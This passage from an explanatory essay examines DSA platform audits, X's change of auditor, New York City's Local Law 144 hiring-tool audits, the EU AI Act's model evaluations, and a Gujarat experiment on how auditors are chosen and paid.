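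Auditors also did very little testing of recommender systems. Platforms have to let users change how their feed works, and Solarova and colleagues found that auditors checked this in three ways. On YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. On Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to find. On TikTok, KPMG gave a negative conclusion because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to the system, and so couldn't establish whether the settings had worked throughout the year. The negative conclusion may only mean that KPMG was more candid than EY about the limits of its evidence.

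An audit that checks only whether a setting exists can miss problems with how it works. The DSA entitles people to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't keep it switched on, and Holznagel notes that EY didn't mention the problem. Similarly, an auditor who compares a platform's documents with its interface can confirm that it offers explanations for its recommendations without finding out whether they are true. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos".

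In the second round, no auditor reached a negative conclusion on the DSA's specific rules for recommender systems, whereas between 13% and 25% of conclusions had been negative a year earlier. Platforms have therefore improved at describing how their feeds work and offering alternatives, but this isn't evidence that the feeds are safe. In its first report on YouTube, EY stated that it was offering no opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms were designed or how they worked in practice, and the audits of TikTok and LinkedIn contained similar passages. Articles 34 and 35 impose a wider duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that recommendations create. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented procedure for assessing these risks, and seldom whether its assessment was correct.

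### No opinion where the regulator is looking

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk, because the European Commission was investigating them. AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok also received no opinion on systemic risk. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026), the Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. It said the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

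The auditors stayed silent about these problems because the regulator was already investigating, so it would be unfair to say they missed them. But the Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to publish these findings. In that time, an auditor with access to Meta's staff and data could have told the public a lot.

### X and its two auditors

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions on duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X mentioned a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving some borderline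 posts up but showing them to fewer people. It had listed this policy only as a remedy, and FTI thought X should also have assessed it as a source of risk.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO.

The second audit, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 75 obligations. BDO reached no conclusion on the ten that the Commission was investigating. For 14 others, X reported that no relevant case had arisen in the ten months covered, so BDO examined the design of the procedures but not whether they worked. One of the 14 was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that no such case arose on a platform of X's size, though X may have dealt with these users under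 its own rules. The remaining 51 conclusions were positive or positive with comments.

BDO still labelled its overall opinion negative because of the ten gaps. Readers can't tell from that label what BDO found, and if they count individual conclusions instead, X seems almost faultless. Skipping obligations can also make a company appear to improve. If an auditor examines 100 obligations and finds ten breaches, 10% of its conclusions are negative. If the next auditor skips five of those ten obligations and finds the other five breaches again, the share falls to about 5%, even though the company has changed nothing. It isn't possible to tell from KPMG's figures how much of the fall from 11% to 6% happened this way.

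The ten gaps included X's duties to keep a public archive of adverts and to give researchers data. Within weeks of the report's publication, the Commission fined X, partly for breaching those two duties.

Albert suspects that X replaced a strict auditor to get a more lenient one. The order of events is consistent with this, but X may have had other reasons, and changing auditors regularly can protect their independence. Holznagel acknowledges that FTI's findings may also have been harsher because X complied less well than other companies. Whatever X's motive, other auditors can see that the firm with the most critical report lost the contract.

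The Commission can impose stricter terms once it has established a breach. According to Eunews (2026), X's plan for complying with the December decision includes an outside assessment, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. Under Article 37, by contrast, X could reject FTI's recommendations as long as it gave reasons.

### The auditors' side

Auditors have a better case for withholding a conclusion than their critics sometimes allow. BDO explained that the Commission's proceedings suggested X might be in breach, but that BDO couldn't obtain enough documents on the reasons and criteria behind the proceedings. An auditor that declares a company compliant shortly before the regulator fines it may face lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, therefore advised that in many cases auditors should give no conclusion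 on duties under investigation.

This is a good reason for an auditor to state its doubts, but a weak reason not to examine the matter. The regulation requires only a high level of confidence, and FTI was able to reach conclusions. An auditor could report what it found and add that the Commission might hold further evidence.

The rules give more support to the auditors' reliance on the platforms' definitions. The regulation bases the audit criteria on the company's own benchmarks. Its introductory text adds that if a company meets those benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who considers seven offences a year far too lenient could take this as an instruction to pass the platform and add a remark. Holznagel argues that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with a company's interpretation of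 it. That is probably the better reading, because the DSA outranks the regulation, but the Commission wrote the introductory text and could clarify it.

The auditors also had no agreed standard for many of these duties. They worked under ISAE 3000, a general standard for checks other than financial audits. It suits systems that change little between inspections, such as a company's accounting controls, better than a constantly changing feed. Nobody had established, for example, what counts as an adequate assessment of the risk to elections. The guidelines on minors suggest that a regulator can fill such gaps, because auditors can now hold platforms to the same published measures. But the guidelines don't entirely explain why FTI was firm with Pornhub, since FTI had been just as critical of X before they existed.

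### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of hiring software, since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. This requirement is much clearer than a duty to reduce risks to elections. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the loan example earlier, comparing the tool's selection rate for each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity, with the rate for the group it selects most often.

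Few employers published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company that says its recruiters give the software's score little weight needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check whether this is true.

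Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for discrimination in American hiring. Employers with worse results could avoid publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law didn't apply to it, so the published ratios can't show how biased hiring software is in general. The law also doesn't require employers to improve a tool that does badly, although using such a tool may break other laws.

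New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, and received two in the first two years. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York's state comptroller, 2025) found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the city had found only one. Applicants rejected by software usually don't know that it was involved, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. The DSA avoids the biggest flaw in New York's approach, which is that companies decide for themselves whether they need an audit, by leaving that decision to the Commission.

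### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a separate EU law, covers the models behind assistants. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for "systemic risks", which here means large-scale harms that come from a model's advanced capabilities. The act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, and a company may do the testing itself.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The exceptions could matter a great deal, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a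 company can argue that its new model is no more dangerous than its last one.

Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the models, including their source code, through an API or by other means. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission chooses the evaluator, a company can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. But the Commission isn't required to examine every model every year.

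The code singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. A wrong dose of fever medicine isn't among them and fits better under the DSA, which treats harm to public health as a systemic risk and applies to ChatGPT as a search engine. Whether anyone tests for it there may depend on how OpenAI describes the risk and how willing its hired auditor is to challenge the company.

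### Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested an alternative. The researchers worked with the state's regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups.

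| | Control group, 240 plants | Treatment group, 233 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a fixed rate |
| Repeat measurements to check the auditor | No | Yes, on a random sample |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No | In the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many reports gave readings just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers rather than measuring badly. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more truthful in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors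 with honest ones.

The plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop is modest, but it matters more than the honest reports because it means better auditing changed what the plants did.

The experiment can't show that the source of the auditors' pay was decisive, because auditors in the treatment group also knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and from the second year they earned more for being accurate. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

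The results also apply only partly to online platforms. Anyone with the right equipment can check a pollution reading by taking another, but two honest experts may disagree about whether X has done enough to protect elections. The complaint against DSA auditors is that they ask easy questions and avoid difficult ones, and a bonus for accuracy wouldn't fix that. Nobody has shown that they invent results. Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. Three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, and conflict-of-interest rules may bar some of them from auditing platforms to which they have sold other services.

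Compliance with some parts of the DSA can be measured as directly as smoke, though. A second team could report 500 illegal posts and time the replies, search the advert archive for adverts it had bought itself, or switch off profiling and check a week later whether it was still off. If a platform failed these tests after an auditor had passed it, the regulator would have good reason to ask why. The threat of such checks would probably improve the audits even if platforms still paid the auditors.

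Somebody would have to run the checks and act on the results. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) propose an audit oversight board for AI in *Outsider Oversight*. It would accredit auditors, set standards for their work and help them get access to systems. One model is the board that has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. An AI audit board could have ruled on whether BDO was entitled to skip ten obligations, written the missing standard for assessing a feed, and asked X why it changed auditors.

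An oversight board alone doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues tackled, since American companies still choose and pay the auditors that the US board inspects. The EU could combine the two ideas by having a board assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. The largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervising them, and a similar fee could finance the fund, but legislators would first have to amend Article 37.
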